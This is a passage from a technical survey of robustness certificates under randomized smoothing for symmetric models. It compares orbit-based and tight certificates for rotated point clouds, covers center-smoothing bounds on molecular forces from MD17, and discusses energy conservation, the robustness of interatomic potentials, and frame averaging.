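This changes the budgeting problem behind the ordinary proof. The worst model used to choose individual locations, and now it has to choose whole orbits. It wants orbits that contribute a lot to the required probability p under the noise around X, but little under the noise around X′. To get the weight of an orbit, add up the Gaussian density over all its members:

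q_X(Z) = average over g in G of exp( −‖g • Z − X‖² / (2σ²) )

The average gives every group element equal weight. For rotations this means a uniformly random rotation, known as the Haar measure of the group. Orbits also differ in size, which multiplies their weight by a further factor, but the factor is the same for X and X′ and cancels in the ratio

Λ(Z) = q_X′(Z) / q_X(Z)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst-case invariant model assigns the predicted class to orbits in increasing order of Λ until they contain a share p of the noise around X. The certificate is the share of the noise around X′ that falls in these orbits. If it exceeds 1/2, the prediction at X′ is the same as at X.

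Λ is constant on each orbit, so the region consists of whole orbits and describes an invariant model. No certificate that uses only invariance and p can be stronger. The tight certificate is therefore always at least as strong as the orbit-based one.

A pure rotation, X′ = XRᵀ, provides a quick check. Averaging over all rotations gives q_X′ = q_X, so Λ is 1 everywhere and, as expected, the top class keeps at least its probability p even for the worst-case invariant classifier.

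### For translations, the two certificates agree

The set of translations is unbounded, so it has no uniform probability distribution, but one can integrate the Gaussian over all shifts t. Write X_c for the centered version of X, and z̄ and x̄ for the averages of the points in Z and X. The squared distance then splits into two parts:

‖Z + 1tᵀ − X‖² = ‖Z_c − X_c‖² + N·‖t + z̄ − x̄‖²

The first part does not depend on t. Integrating the second over all t gives the same constant for every Z, X and X′. What remains is

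Λ(Z) = exp( (‖Z_c − X_c‖² − ‖Z_c − X′_c‖²) / (2σ²) )

This is the ordinary density ratio with centered clouds in place of the original ones. The worst region is again a half-space, and the top class at X′ has probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ − 1Δ̄ᵀ‖/σ )

The condition for exceeding 1/2 is exactly the orbit-based condition. For a centered perturbation, the worst black-box model is defined by a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Translating a cloud moves it parallel to this boundary, so the model is already translation-invariant, and excluding models that are not invariant does not strengthen the certificate.

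### For rotations, the tight certificate can be stronger

Rotations leave the norm of Z unchanged, so only the inner product between the rotated Z and X matters. In the plane, as the rotation angle θ varies, this product traces a cosine curve with amplitude

ρ_X(Z) = √( ⟨Z, X⟩² + ⟨Z, XJ⟩² )

where J is a quarter turn. Averaging the exponential of a cosine over a full circle defines the modified Bessel function I₀:

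I₀(u) = average over θ of exp(u·cos θ)

The ratio becomes

Λ(Z) = exp( (‖X‖² − ‖X′‖²) / (2σ²) ) · I₀(ρ_X′(Z)/σ²) / I₀(ρ_X(Z)/σ²)

The amplitude ρ_X(Z) is also the inner product of X and Z when Z is rotated into its best alignment with X. The orbit-based certificate uses only this best rotation, while the tight certificate averages over all rotations. When u is large, I₀(u) grows almost like exp(u), so rotations near the best one dominate the average and the two certificates nearly coincide.

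The region defined by Λ no longer has a flat boundary, and its probability has no simple formula. One can estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw noisy copies Z of X and compute Λ for each. Choose a threshold low enough that, with high confidence, the region below it holds at most a share p.
2. Draw noisy copies of X′ and count how many have Λ below the threshold.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound. If the bound exceeds 1/2, the certificate covers X′.

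None of this requires running the network. Λ depends on Z only through its inner products with X, XJ, X′ and X′J, so one can sample these four numbers directly, and drawing millions of samples takes little compute. Each of the two batches adds a small failure probability to the one from estimating p.

The result also depends on more than the length of the perturbation. For rotation in the plane, it depends on the norms of X and Δ and on the inner products of Δ with X and with XJ. The certificate therefore cannot be summarized by one radius per input. Certifying a set of perturbations requires finding the combination of these quantities within the set that gives the weakest guarantee.

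In three dimensions, the average over rotations becomes an integral over one variable:

½ ∫ I₀( ½(s₁ − s₂)(1 − u) ) · I₀( ½(s₁ + s₂)(1 + u) ) · exp(s₃u) du, for u from −1 to 1

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the singular values of ZᵀX/σ², with a minus sign on s₃ if the matrix's determinant is negative. The same values determine the best alignment. If the model is also invariant to translation, one centers the clouds and then applies the formulas for rotation.

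Averaging over reorderings, by contrast, means summing N! terms, one for each permutation. The sum equals the permanent of an N × N matrix, which is similar to the determinant but has no known efficient exact algorithm. So for a cloud of 1,024 points, the orbit-based certificate is the only practical choice.

### A case where the gain is large

Schuchardt and Günnemann explored the certificate for 2D rotation by varying its parameters directly, without a trained network. Using the invariance helped most clearly against attacks that scale up the whole point cloud. With σ = 0.5, a cloud of norm 0.01 and p = 0.8, it raised the largest certified perturbation from about 0.4 to 0.73.

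The first number is the ordinary radius, 0.5·Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.42. The orbit-based certificate cannot improve on it, because no rotation brings a scaled-up cloud closer to the original.

The second number follows from a short calculation. A cloud of norm 0.01 is practically at the origin when the noise has σ = 0.5. For an ordinary model, the worst case is a half-space that contains 80% of the noise around the origin. A rotation-invariant model cannot have such a boundary, because a half turn maps each Z to −Z, and both must get the same label. The worst invariant region is a disk in the plane spanned by X′ and X′J, with the other coordinates free. To contain 80% of the noise, the disk must have a radius of 1.79σ. The share of the noise inside it falls to one half when the noise is moved off center by 1.46σ, or 0.73.

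The advantage disappears quickly as the cloud gets larger. Scaling attacks on larger clouds again lead to a disk, with these results for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8:

| Norm of the cloud | Orbit-based | Tight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 5.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

When the norm is twice σ, the tight certificate is only 4% larger than the orbit-based one. Far from the origin, the orbit of a cloud is a large circle, and the short arc that the noise covers is almost straight. Rotation then acts locally like a translation, for which the orbit-based certificate is already optimal.

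The first row is also a setting where no classifier could be useful. Two clouds of norm 0.01 are at most 0.02 apart, so with σ = 0.5 their smoothed class probabilities differ by at most 1.6 percentage points, whatever the base model. A smoothed model that favors one class with probability 0.8 on one such cloud must therefore favor it on all others of that norm. The example proves that the orbit-based certificate is not tight for rotations, but it provides little evidence about how often the difference matters.

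### Results on digits and ModelNet40

To test whether the difference between the tight and orbit-based certificates matters in practice, Schuchardt and Günnemann compared them on point clouds made from MNIST's handwritten digits and on ModelNet40. If a network lacked the required rotation invariance, they added it by averaging over several poses. The tight certificate covered no sample that the orbit-based one missed.

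This is because the norms of the point clouds are large relative to the noise. The digit clouds have an average norm of 10.67, which is 107 times the noise level of σ = 0.1. For a scaling attack at this ratio, the tight certificate is less than 0.01% larger. The ratio is also high on ModelNet40. If the points of an object lie 0.5 from its center on average, a cloud of 1,024 points has a norm of at least 16, which is 64 times the largest σ used in the 2023 experiments (0.25).

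The two certificates agree when σ is small relative to the cloud's norm, and nearly every useful model of large clouds works in that range, not only the models for these two datasets. With N points in the plane, the typical size of a coordinate is the norm divided by √(2N). If σ is as large as the norm, the noise is typically √(2N) times as large as the coordinate it is added to, or about 14 times for 100 points, which would leave little of the shape to classify. Inputs with only two or three points are the most plausible exception.

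The difference between either method and the black-box certificate was much larger. With σ = 0.1, the share of digits certified by the black-box method fell close to zero when the attack included a rotation of just 2 degrees. A rotation by θ moves a flat cloud by 2·‖X‖·sin(θ/2), so one can work out what the black-box certificate would need for a digit of average norm:

| Rotation | Distance moved | p needed, black-box | p needed, orbit-based |
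| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5° | 0.09 | 0.824 | above 0.5 |
| 1° | 0.19 | 0.969 | above 0.5 |
| 1.5° | 0.28 | 0.997 | above 0.5 |
| 2° | 0.37 | 0.9999 | above 0.5 |

With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.32. Turning an average digit by 2 degrees moves it farther than that, so even a perfect base model could not get a black-box certificate for it. Digits with a norm below about 9.2 move less than 0.32 and can still get a certificate if the vote is almost unanimous, which would explain why the share falls close to zero but does not reach it.

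More noise would not solve the problem. Covering a quarter turn would take a certified radius of 15.1, which requires σ = 4.7 even with a unanimous vote. In a flat cloud of 100 points with norm 10.67, a typical coordinate is 0.75, so the noise would be about six times as large as the coordinates that define the shape.

A rotation-invariant model is robust to pure rotations by definition, without any smoothing. The orbit-based certificate is useful when a rotation is combined with another perturbation. Suppose an attacker moves some points by a total Frobenius distance of 0.1 and then rotates the digit by 2 degrees. Undoing the rotation leaves a distance of at most 0.1, so p = 0.85 is enough to certify the prediction. The black-box certificate generally has to cover both changes together, and for an average digit it usually fails.

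### Which certificate to use

The orbit-based certificate is the right default. It turns an existing radius into a radius in action-induced distance, which one can report without naming particular perturbations. If the group contains only translations, it is also the strongest certificate obtainable from invariance and p, so one only needs to center the perturbation. If the group includes reorderings, any one-to-one alignment that brings the perturbation within the radius is enough, and the tight certificate is impractical for point clouds of ordinary size.

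For rotations, whether the tight certificate is worth computing depends on how large the norm of the point cloud is relative to σ, measured after centering if the model is also invariant to translation. If the norm is more than a few times σ, as in all the point cloud experiments, the tight certificate is not worth computing. If the norm is around 2σ or less, the tight certificate can cover noticeably more inputs, but it is worth checking first that the smoothed model can still tell the classes apart at that noise level.

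## Certifying predicted forces on molecules

Predicted forces change a little with almost every movement of the atoms. Two noisy copies of a molecule therefore practically never give identical forces, so no prediction can win a majority vote as a class label can. A certificate for forces instead bounds their change by a tolerance δ for all perturbations of size up to ε.

Schuchardt and colleagues measure the change as an average over the atoms:

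d_out(F, F′) = (1/N) Σₙ ‖Fₙ − F′ₙ‖

Because δ bounds the average change in force across atoms, the force on a single atom can change by much more than δ. Ethanol has nine atoms, so with δ = 0.04 the force on one atom can change by 0.36 if the other eight forces stay the same.

### The center smoothing procedure

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, introduced center smoothing for outputs of this kind. It works with any output distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Finding the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs can be intractable, so the practical procedure uses one of the sampled outputs as the center:

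1. **Sample outputs.** Run the base model on n noisy copies of X.
2. **Choose the center.** For each output, compute the median distance to all n outputs. The output z with the smallest median distance r becomes the prediction.
3. **Test for abstention.** Draw n fresh copies and find the share ρ of their outputs that lie within r of z. Let Δ₁ = √( ln(2/α₁) / (2n) ). Abstain if Δ₁ or 1/2 − ρ + Δ₁ is larger than a slack Δ fixed in advance.
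4. **Find the enlarged quantile.** Draw m more copies and compute the distance of each output from z. Set p = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε/σ ) and q = p + √( ln(1/α₂) / (2m) ). Let R̂ be the q-quantile of the distances.
5. **Report the bound** δ = 3R̂.

Schuchardt and colleagues used n = m = 10,000, Δ = 0.05 and α₁ = α₂ = 0.005. With these values, the procedure abstains if fewer than 46.7% of the fresh outputs lie within r of z. About half of the outputs should lie within that distance, so abstentions are rare for almost any base model, and a lack of abstentions is not evidence of robustness.

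The quantile depends on ε as follows.

| ε/σ | p | q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.566 |
| 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.751 |
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.886 |
| 1.5 | 0.948 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.9995 |

At ε = 2σ, R̂ is the fifth-largest of the 10,000 distances, so the bound depends on a few extreme outputs. Slightly above 2σ, q exceeds 1, so the procedure cannot certify anything. Using a million samples raises this limit only to about 2.8σ. The bound is also positive at ε = 0, because z is chosen randomly and a second run on the same molecule would return a different output.

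### Where the factor of three comes from

Suppose an attacker moves the input from X to X′, at most ε away. The ball of radius R̂ around z then contains more than 1/2 + Δ of the outputs at X′, because of the choice of p and the Gaussian bound from the half-space argument.

Let r′ be the radius of the smallest ball, with any center, that holds at least 1/2 + Δ of the outputs at X′. The ball of radius R̂ around z is one such ball, so r′ ≤ R̂.

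Running steps 1 to 3 at X′ gives another center, z′. If a ball of radius r′ holds the required share, any two points in it are at most 2r′ apart, so a ball of radius 2r′ around any sampled output inside it covers all of it. Restricting the choice of center to sampled outputs therefore at most doubles the radius. If the procedure does not abstain, the ball of radius 2r′ around z′ holds at least 1/2 − Δ of the outputs, except with probability α₁.

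The two shares add up to more than 1, so the balls around z and z′ must have a point in common. By the triangle inequality,

d_out(z, z′) ≤ R̂ + 2r′ ≤ 3R̂

The exact smallest ball would make the factor 2. Kumar and Goldstein point out that good approximations of this ball exist for Euclidean distance, so certifying forces in Frobenius distance could bring the factor close to 2.

The remaining failure probability, α₂, covers the quantile estimate. The total 99% confidence applies to each perturbed input separately, because the prediction at X′ uses its own random samples.

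Step 2 computes the distance between every pair of outputs, which is about 50 million distances for n = 10,000. Kumar and Goldstein also describe a faster version that considers only about 30 candidate centers and needs only 300,000 distances. The factor remains 3, and the chance that none of the 30 candidates lies in the smallest ball is below one in a billion.

### Results on MD17

MD17 consists of eight datasets, each with 133,770 to 993,237 configurations of a single molecule. For each molecule, Schuchardt and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 configurations and certified its predictions on another 1,000. Their main base model was DimeNet++, which predicts an energy and differentiates it to get the forces. They smoothed it with σ = 1 femtometer (fm), or 0.00001 Å, which is tiny compared with the thermal motion of atoms. They did not add noise during training. They mainly wanted the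 certificates to bound the effect of measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps, rather than deliberate attacks.

DimeNet++ had average test errors between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å, depending on the molecule. For perturbations of up to 2 fm, the average bounds δ were 2 to 13 times smaller than these errors. The smoothed model never abstained. Certifying one configuration requires 30,000 force predictions and took 38 seconds on an older consumer graphics card, so certifying 1,000 configurations took 10.5 hours. As with classifiers, the same samples can be used for every value of ε, and the experiment evaluated 1,000 values.

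Two other networks show that accuracy and robustness can diverge. All values are in kcal/mol/Å, and the ranges cover the eight molecules.

| Network | Average test error | Average bound δ, up to 2 fm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SchNet | 0.51–1.89 | 0.04–0.12 |
| SphereNet | 0.45–1.40 | 0.35–1.61 |

SphereNet was more accurate than SchNet, but Schuchardt and colleagues report that its bounds were more than ten times looser and varied much more between training runs. The looser bounds imply that SphereNet's predicted forces varied far more under the same tiny noise. One possible cause is its use of torsion angles, which can jump when several atoms lie almost on a line, but the experiment did not test this.

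Schuchardt and colleagues also smoothed DimeNet++ with σ = 10 fm and 100 fm. The largest certifiable ε grew linearly with σ, and the average δ grew approximately linearly. They attribute this to the network being nearly linear over such short distances, so that ten times the noise spreads the outputs ten times as far. At 1 fm, DimeNet++ had bounds similar to SchNet's, so linear growth would put its bounds at several kcal/mol/Å at 100 fm, well above the test errors. More noise therefore allows larger perturbations to be certified, but with proportionally looser bounds. For a given ε, the best σ is only slightly larger than ε/2. Kumar and Goldstein likewise found that less noise gave tighter bounds at the same ε.

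A rough calculation suggests that the bounds are conservative. The stiffest bonds in ethanol have a force constant of about 1,000 kcal/mol/Å². Moving the two atoms of such a bond apart by a total Frobenius distance of 2 fm changes the force on each by about 0.03 kcal/mol/Å. Averaged over ethanol's nine atoms, the change is 0.006, whereas SchNet's bound is 0.04. Apart from the factor of three, the gap arises mainly because the noise moves all atoms in all directions at once, so R̂ combines the effects of every bond, while a perturbation of fixed size has to concentrate on a single direction.

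The published bounds may be too small, however. Schuchardt and colleagues write that the certified δ always lies between the median and the maximum sampled distance. That is true of R̂, but 3R̂ can exceed the maximum. If the reported values leave out the factor of three, the correct bounds for DimeNet++ would range from about 0.25 to 1.5 times the test error. Their published code should show whether the factor was left out.

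### Tighter bounds from the median and the mean

The median can replace center smoothing for energies, and its bound has no factor of three. But certifying the energy does not certify the forces, because forces depend on the slope of the energy surface. Ripples 0.01 kcal/mol high that repeat every 0.001 Å could have slopes of up to 31 kcal/mol/Å.

For forces, the alternative is the mean. The simplest certificate assumes that the force matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most L, which clipping can ensure. The mean then changes by at most

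2L · erf( ε / (2√2·σ) )

where erf is the error function and erf(…) is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two noise distributions give to the same region. Kumar and Goldstein quote a version with the sum of the largest and smallest output norms in place of 2L. That version is unsafe for forces, which can reverse direction. A force that switches from L to −L and passes through zero on the way has a smallest norm of zero, yet its mean can change by almost the full 2L·erf(…).

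This bound is valid but usually far too loose, because it allows the outputs to vary over the whole permitted range. With L = 100 kcal/mol/Å and ε = σ, it gives 77 kcal/mol/Å, however little the sampled forces differ. The variance certificate of Zhang and Frank, given earlier as a radius, uses the observed spread instead. It follows from a short argument. Let Λ be the ratio of the noise density around X′ to the density around X. The change in the mean equals the average of (h − f(X))·(Λ − 1) over noisy copies of X, where h is the base model's output. If the outputs have variance at most C, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average by

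√C · √( exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 )

Zhang and Frank tighten the bound with the gradient G of the smoothed model. They split Λ − 1 into a part that is linear in the noise and a remainder. The linear part changes the mean by at most ε‖G‖. The remainder affects only the nonlinear part of the base model, whose variance is at most C − σ²‖G‖². The total change is therefore at most

ε‖G‖ + √( C − σ²‖G‖² ) · √( exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ² )

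For small ε/σ, the last factor shrinks with the square of ε/σ, so the gradient term dominates. At ε/σ = 0.28, for example, this factor is 0.056, compared with 0.286 in the variance bound.

The next table compares the rules for a scalar output that is linear over the range of the noise. Values are in units of the output's standard deviation on noisy copies. Only the row for center smoothing accounts for sampling error, using the allowances given above for 10,000 samples.

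| Rule | ε = σ/2 | ε = σ | ε = 2σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest true change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean, from the variance | 0.53 | 1.31 | 7.3 |
| Mean, from variance and gradient | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Center smoothing | 3.5 | 4.7 | 10.5 |

For a nearly linear model, the median and the gradient-based mean give almost exactly the true change, so center smoothing loses a lot of precision in exchange for its generality. This matters on MD17, where models seem to be nearly linear. For force vectors, however, the gradient version needs the derivatives of all smoothed forces as well as the largest variance in any direction, and the derivatives are much harder to estimate.

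Zhang and Frank used an E(2)-equivariant network for their test on the rotation angle of handwritten digits, where E(2) is the two-dimensional counterpart of E(3). They set the tolerance to 10 degrees and gave each method the noise level that maximized its average radius on 100 test digits. The baseline, α-smoothing, discards extreme outputs before averaging and bases its certificate on the share of outputs that fall in an acceptance region. Both of Zhang and Frank's versions below also use the known limits on the angle.

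| Method | Best σ | Average radius | Correct and certified at radius 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean and variance | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% |
| Mean, variance and gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% |

Using the gradient makes strong noise usable, whereas α-smoothing certified nothing at σ = 0.5 and above. The ranking was different for predicting a person's age from a photograph with a tolerance of six years. The average radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it, and 0.82 with α-smoothing, which failed completely on 59 of 100 images.

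The comparison is inexact because the 90% success probability is a statistical confidence level for Zhang and Frank's method but the share of accepted outputs for α-smoothing. Their confidence intervals also hold only approximately, in the limit of many samples. In a separate test at σ = 0.5, they searched for attacks on 100 digits and found successful ones within the search range for 82, on average at 3.4 times the certified radius. But two attacks succeeded inside the certified radius, one at 0.39 times that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error, which they expected at their confidence level. Center smoothing gives a weaker bound, but its confidence level holds for any finite number of samples.

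### Energy conservation

If a network predicts an energy U and returns the forces F = −∇U, those forces are conservative, meaning they do no net work around a closed loop. In a simulation of an isolated molecule, the total energy then stays constant up to integration error. Smoothing can make the forces non-conservative even if it preserves equivariance to rotations and permutations.

Averaging preserves it. For Gaussian noise E,

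mean of F(X + E) = −mean of ∇U(X + E) = −∇( mean of U(X + E) )

The last step swaps the order of averaging and differentiation, which is valid if U is smooth and does not grow too fast. The averaged forces are therefore the exact forces of a smoothed energy surface. If the base model predicts forces directly rather than deriving them from an energy, averaging generally does not make them conservative.

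Clipping usually makes conservative forces non-conservative. It multiplies the force matrix F by a factor s(X) that depends on the norm of the forces, and s·F is conservative only if s is constant along every surface of constant energy. In a real molecule, forces of different strength occur at the same energy, because stiff and soft bonds can store the same amount of energy. Clipping therefore keeps the forces conservative only if the limit is so high that they never reach it.

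The forces that center smoothing produces generally don't come from an energy either. For example, suppose a particle in the plane has an energy equal to the largest of 0, x and 2y. Its force is (0, 0) where x and y are both negative, and (−1, 0) or (0, −2) elsewhere. With σ = 1, the smoothed force is zero where Φ(−x)·Φ(−y) > 1/2, because more than half of the noisy copies then have zero force. Just outside this region, the smallest ball that holds half of the outputs must also include the closest nonzero force, (−1, 0), so the smoothed force is the ball's center, (−0.5, 0).

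The edge of the region is a curve through (−0.2, −1.09) and (−1.09, −0.2). If the particle moves just outside the curve from the first point to the second, the smoothed force does 0.45 units of work on it. If it then returns just inside the curve, the force is zero. Each round trip adds 0.45 units of energy that has no source. Smoothing with the mean instead would make the total work around the loop zero.

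*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) explains that if forces do net work around a closed loop, the energy drifts in long simulated trajectories. The effect should be very small at σ = 1 fm, because the smoothed forces are close to the original ones, but it can grow with σ.

Averaging over a finite number of noise samples also introduces errors in simulations. If every simulation step uses fresh noise, the average force has a random error that can heat the molecule. If all steps use the same n noise matrices E₁, …, Eₙ, the average force is exactly the negative gradient of the average of U(X + Eᵢ), so energy is conserved for any n, but the model is only approximately rotation-equivariant. Using more samples reduces both the random force error and the equivariance error.

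Hänseroth and Dreßler describe a test for whether forces are conservative that also works for a smoothed model with fixed noise. If the forces are conservative, the matrix J of derivatives of all force components with respect to all coordinates is symmetric, so uᵀJv = vᵀJu for any two directions u and v. Estimating both sides takes only a few force evaluations, however large the molecule is.

*Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) proposes energy conservation in simulations as a practical test for models. Among models that pass, test errors better indicate how well a model predicts physical properties. For simulation, the mean of unclipped forces with a variance-based bound is therefore more attractive than center smoothing, if one can justify an upper bound on the variance.

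### Robustness of current interatomic potentials

Interatomic potentials are models that predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. Pretrained versions now cover much of the periodic table, and recent studies measure their robustness rather than prove it.

Several of these studies find serious failures that average errors do not reveal. *FP-DeErr* (2026), which breaks down the force errors of such models by size, reports that the model UMA predicts typical forces very well, but for 0.65% of atoms the predicted force magnitude is off by more than 5 eV/Å (115 kcal/mol/Å). These errors appear on the MatPES dataset but not on a test set from OMat24. The MD17 bounds are also averages, so they could obscure a few configurations with a very large δ. Reporting the share of configurations below a given δ would avoid this.

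Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Design*, look for artificial bumps in the energy surface. They stretch and compress one bond in each of 485 molecules and compare the predicted forces with quantum-mechanical calculations at 100 bond lengths. Their measure is the worst mismatch in how quickly the forces change along the bond. It correlates strongly with the stability of simulations and takes far less computation than running them. One source of bumps is a network that uses only the k nearest neighbors of each atom, because its output can jump when two neighbors swap ranks. Liu and colleagues replaced this ranking with a smooth one.

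A smoothing certificate at an ordinary configuration would not detect such a bump, because the bump lies far outside the certified radius. Computing δ at many points along the stretched bond could reveal it, since the forces predicted under noise vary widely where the energy surface is rough. *MLIP Arena* (2025) measures similar defects, including energy jumps, sudden reversals of the force and mismatches between the force and the slope of the energy. According to *UniFFBench* (2025), rough force curves can require such small time steps that simulations fail.

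Hänseroth and Dreßler test 64 pretrained potentials against fourteen exact physical requirements, such as correct behavior under rotation and agreement between forces and energy. Models with similar reported accuracy differ by two orders of magnitude in how well they meet these requirements. In one case, fine-tuning reduced a model's errors on reference data but damaged its energy surface enough that simulations failed. The paper calls these tests certification, but they measure deviations only at selected configurations and do not bound how large the deviations could be at nearby ones.

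Other studies deliberately search for failures. In *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025) move atoms until the model's calibrated uncertainty indicates an error of a chosen size, then add the resulting structures to the training data. For liquid water and for water in a porous material, this method produced stable models from hundreds of training structures, while earlier approaches typically needed thousands.

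In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) searched over chemical compositions instead of atomic positions. They also tested whether the potential CHGNet's sensitivity to noise predicts which materials it gets wrong. For 200 materials, they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 Å, a thousand times the noise in the main MD17 experiment, and measured how much CHGNet's predictions varied. This variation had a correlation of only 0.04 with failures. The estimates are rough because they used five noisy copies per material, but the result is plausible, since stable predictions can still be wrong.

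Basu and Chakraborty also produce proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The proofs start from a range of compositions that sampling suggests is safe and verify what follows under stated physical assumptions. They do not bound how much the forces can change when the atoms move.

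## When the model has the symmetry only approximately or not at all

Proposition 2 extends an ordinary certificate to all rotated copies of an input only if the smoothed model is exactly equivariant. So far, this symmetry has come from an exactly equivariant base model, but many strong models are not exactly equivariant. The interatomic potentials in *Orb-v3* (2025) and in the PET and AllScAIP families have no built-in rotation symmetry. For images, Schuchardt and colleagues name vision transformers as non-equivariant models that can outperform equivariant ones. They add that interpolation between pixels can break the symmetry of a network that is equivariant in principle.

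One reason to leave the symmetry out is speed. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, note that rotation-equivariant architectures can be 10 to 100 times slower than others. The usual substitute is to train on randomly rotated copies of the data. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the remaining symmetry error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. The Orb-v3 models that derive forces from an energy also use a training penalty called equigrad, which penalizes how quickly the predicted energy changes when the atoms start to rotate.

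### Measuring equivariance error

To measure the equivariance error at an input, rotate the input at random, run the model, and rotate the prediction back. An exactly equivariant model gives the same result for every rotation. For other models, Shen and colleagues use the variance of these results as the equivariance error. If the loss is the mean squared error, it splits exactly into two parts:

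total loss = loss of the average rotated-back prediction + variance of the rotated-back predictions

Five to ten rotations per input usually give a stable estimate. The variance should have n − 1 in the denominator, because dividing by n underestimates it.

For EScAIP, a force model trained on 950,000 molecular configurations, the variance across rotations made up about 0.1% of the validation loss. For Proteína, a generator of protein structures, it reached about 6% at some stages of generation. Because these are shares of a squared error, 0.1% means that rotating the input typically changes the prediction by about 3% of the model's typical error, and 6% means about 24%. Even 3% matters for a certificate, since the tightest average bounds for DimeNet++ on MD17 were only about 8% of its test error.

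Hänseroth and Dreßler rotate a cluster of 13 atoms in eight random ways and compute the score

exp( −( energy deviation / 0.001 eV + force deviation / 0.001 eV/Å ) )

Families with built-in rotation symmetry, such as MACE, GRACE and NequIP, score above 0.98. The PET, Orb and AllScAIP models score 0.000, including two Orb-v3 models of the kind trained with equigrad. A force deviation of 0.008 eV/Å is enough to lower the score to 0.000, so a model with that score may have a deviation this small or one far larger. This deviation equals 0.18 kcal/mol/Å, about the size of DimeNet++'s smallest test error on MD17.

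*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) finds that networks with lower equivariance error in their internal representations make more accurate predictions. The comparison uses models trained on one, two and four million molecules, so the additional data could explain both improvements.

### Why a small average error is not a guarantee

An average over random rotations can miss a complete failure that occurs at only a small share of rotations. The rotations within 5 degrees of any given one make up about one in 28,000 of all rotations. If a model fails only there, a test with eight random rotations will miss the failure 99.97% of the time, but an attacker can choose one of those rotations. Testing more rotations only bounds how common failures are. If 10,000 random rotations all pass, the share that would fail is below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence, but it may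 not be zero.

A certificate needs the largest deviation instead. Suppose that rotating any X′ within distance ε of X, predicting, and rotating back never changes the prediction by more than η. If the model also has an ordinary certificate with tolerance δ, the triangle inequality gives

d_out( f(X), g⁻¹ • f(g • X′) ) ≤ δ + η

Approximate symmetry would then add η to the tolerance. But proving a value of η requires covering every rotation, and each smoothing certificate covers only a small range of them. For a point cloud of norm 16, a certified radius of 0.25 covers rotations of only about one degree. Covering all orientations this way would take millions of poses, each with 10,000 noisy copies. Making the model exactly symmetric takes far less computation.

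### Canonical poses and frame averaging

A canonical pose is a standard orientation computed from the input, such as the one in which a point cloud's principal axes line up with the coordinate axes. All rotated copies of a cloud then reach the network in the same pose. A model that predicts forces must then rotate them back to the input's original orientation.

The principal axes leave some choice, because each axis can point either way. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, therefore average over all the possibilities. A frame F(X) is a set of group elements that moves with the input, so F(k • X) = k·F(X) for every group element k. The symmetric model is

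f(X) = average over g in F(X) of g • h(g⁻¹ • X)

Replacing X with k • X changes each g to k·g. The network's input stays the same, because (k·g)⁻¹ • k • X = g⁻¹ • X, and its output gains a factor k. The model is therefore exactly equivariant for any network h.

For three-dimensional point clouds, the principal axes give a frame of four rotations, or eight elements if the group includes reflections. Reordering the points does not change the axes, so a network that ignores point order remains permutation-invariant when averaged over the frame. With rotations alone, each noisy copy requires four network evaluations.

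If the group is small, one can average over all of it. Hänseroth and Dreßler found that UMA and several other potentials respect rotations much better than inversion through a point. Averaging the stresses predicted for a crystal and its inverted copy restores inversion symmetry exactly and takes only two model evaluations.

Smoothing must compute the pose from each noisy copy, so that the pose computation is part of the base model. The base model is then exactly invariant, and the certified radius holds in registration distance. If smoothing instead computes the pose from the clean input and adds the noise afterwards, the certificate covers only changes to the cloud in its standard pose, but an attacker changes the raw cloud, which can also change the pose. In the earlier example of four points at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), two clouds only 0.02 apart had principal axes at right angles to each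 other.

### Jumps in the canonical pose

Such jumps are unavoidable. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that when a point cloud in three dimensions has three or more points, no canonical pose for rotations varies continuously with the input. The same is true of canonical orderings for points in two or more dimensions.

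Suppose a rule rotates two points in the plane so that the first lies on the positive horizontal axis. If the points are at (0.001, 0) and (1, 0), no rotation is needed. If the first point moves to (−0.001, 0), the rule rotates both points by 180 degrees, which puts the second at (−1, 0). Moving one point by 0.002 has therefore changed the network's input by 2. A different rule would have jumps at other inputs.

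Averaging over a few poses does not preserve continuity in general. Dym and colleagues show that for rotations in the plane, no finite frame with equal weights keeps every continuous network continuous, and that for reorderings, only the average over all N! orderings does. They recommend weighted frames, in which a pose's weight falls to zero before the pose becomes ambiguous. In three dimensions, such a frame can contain up to N(N − 1) poses, which is more than a million for 1,024 points, so in practice one would sample from it.

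One experiment compared methods for reordering points, using handwritten digits that were each converted to 100 points in random order. The classifier was an ordinary network whose output depends on the order of its inputs.

| Treatment of the point order | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25.5% |
| Sort by horizontal coordinate | 85.6% |
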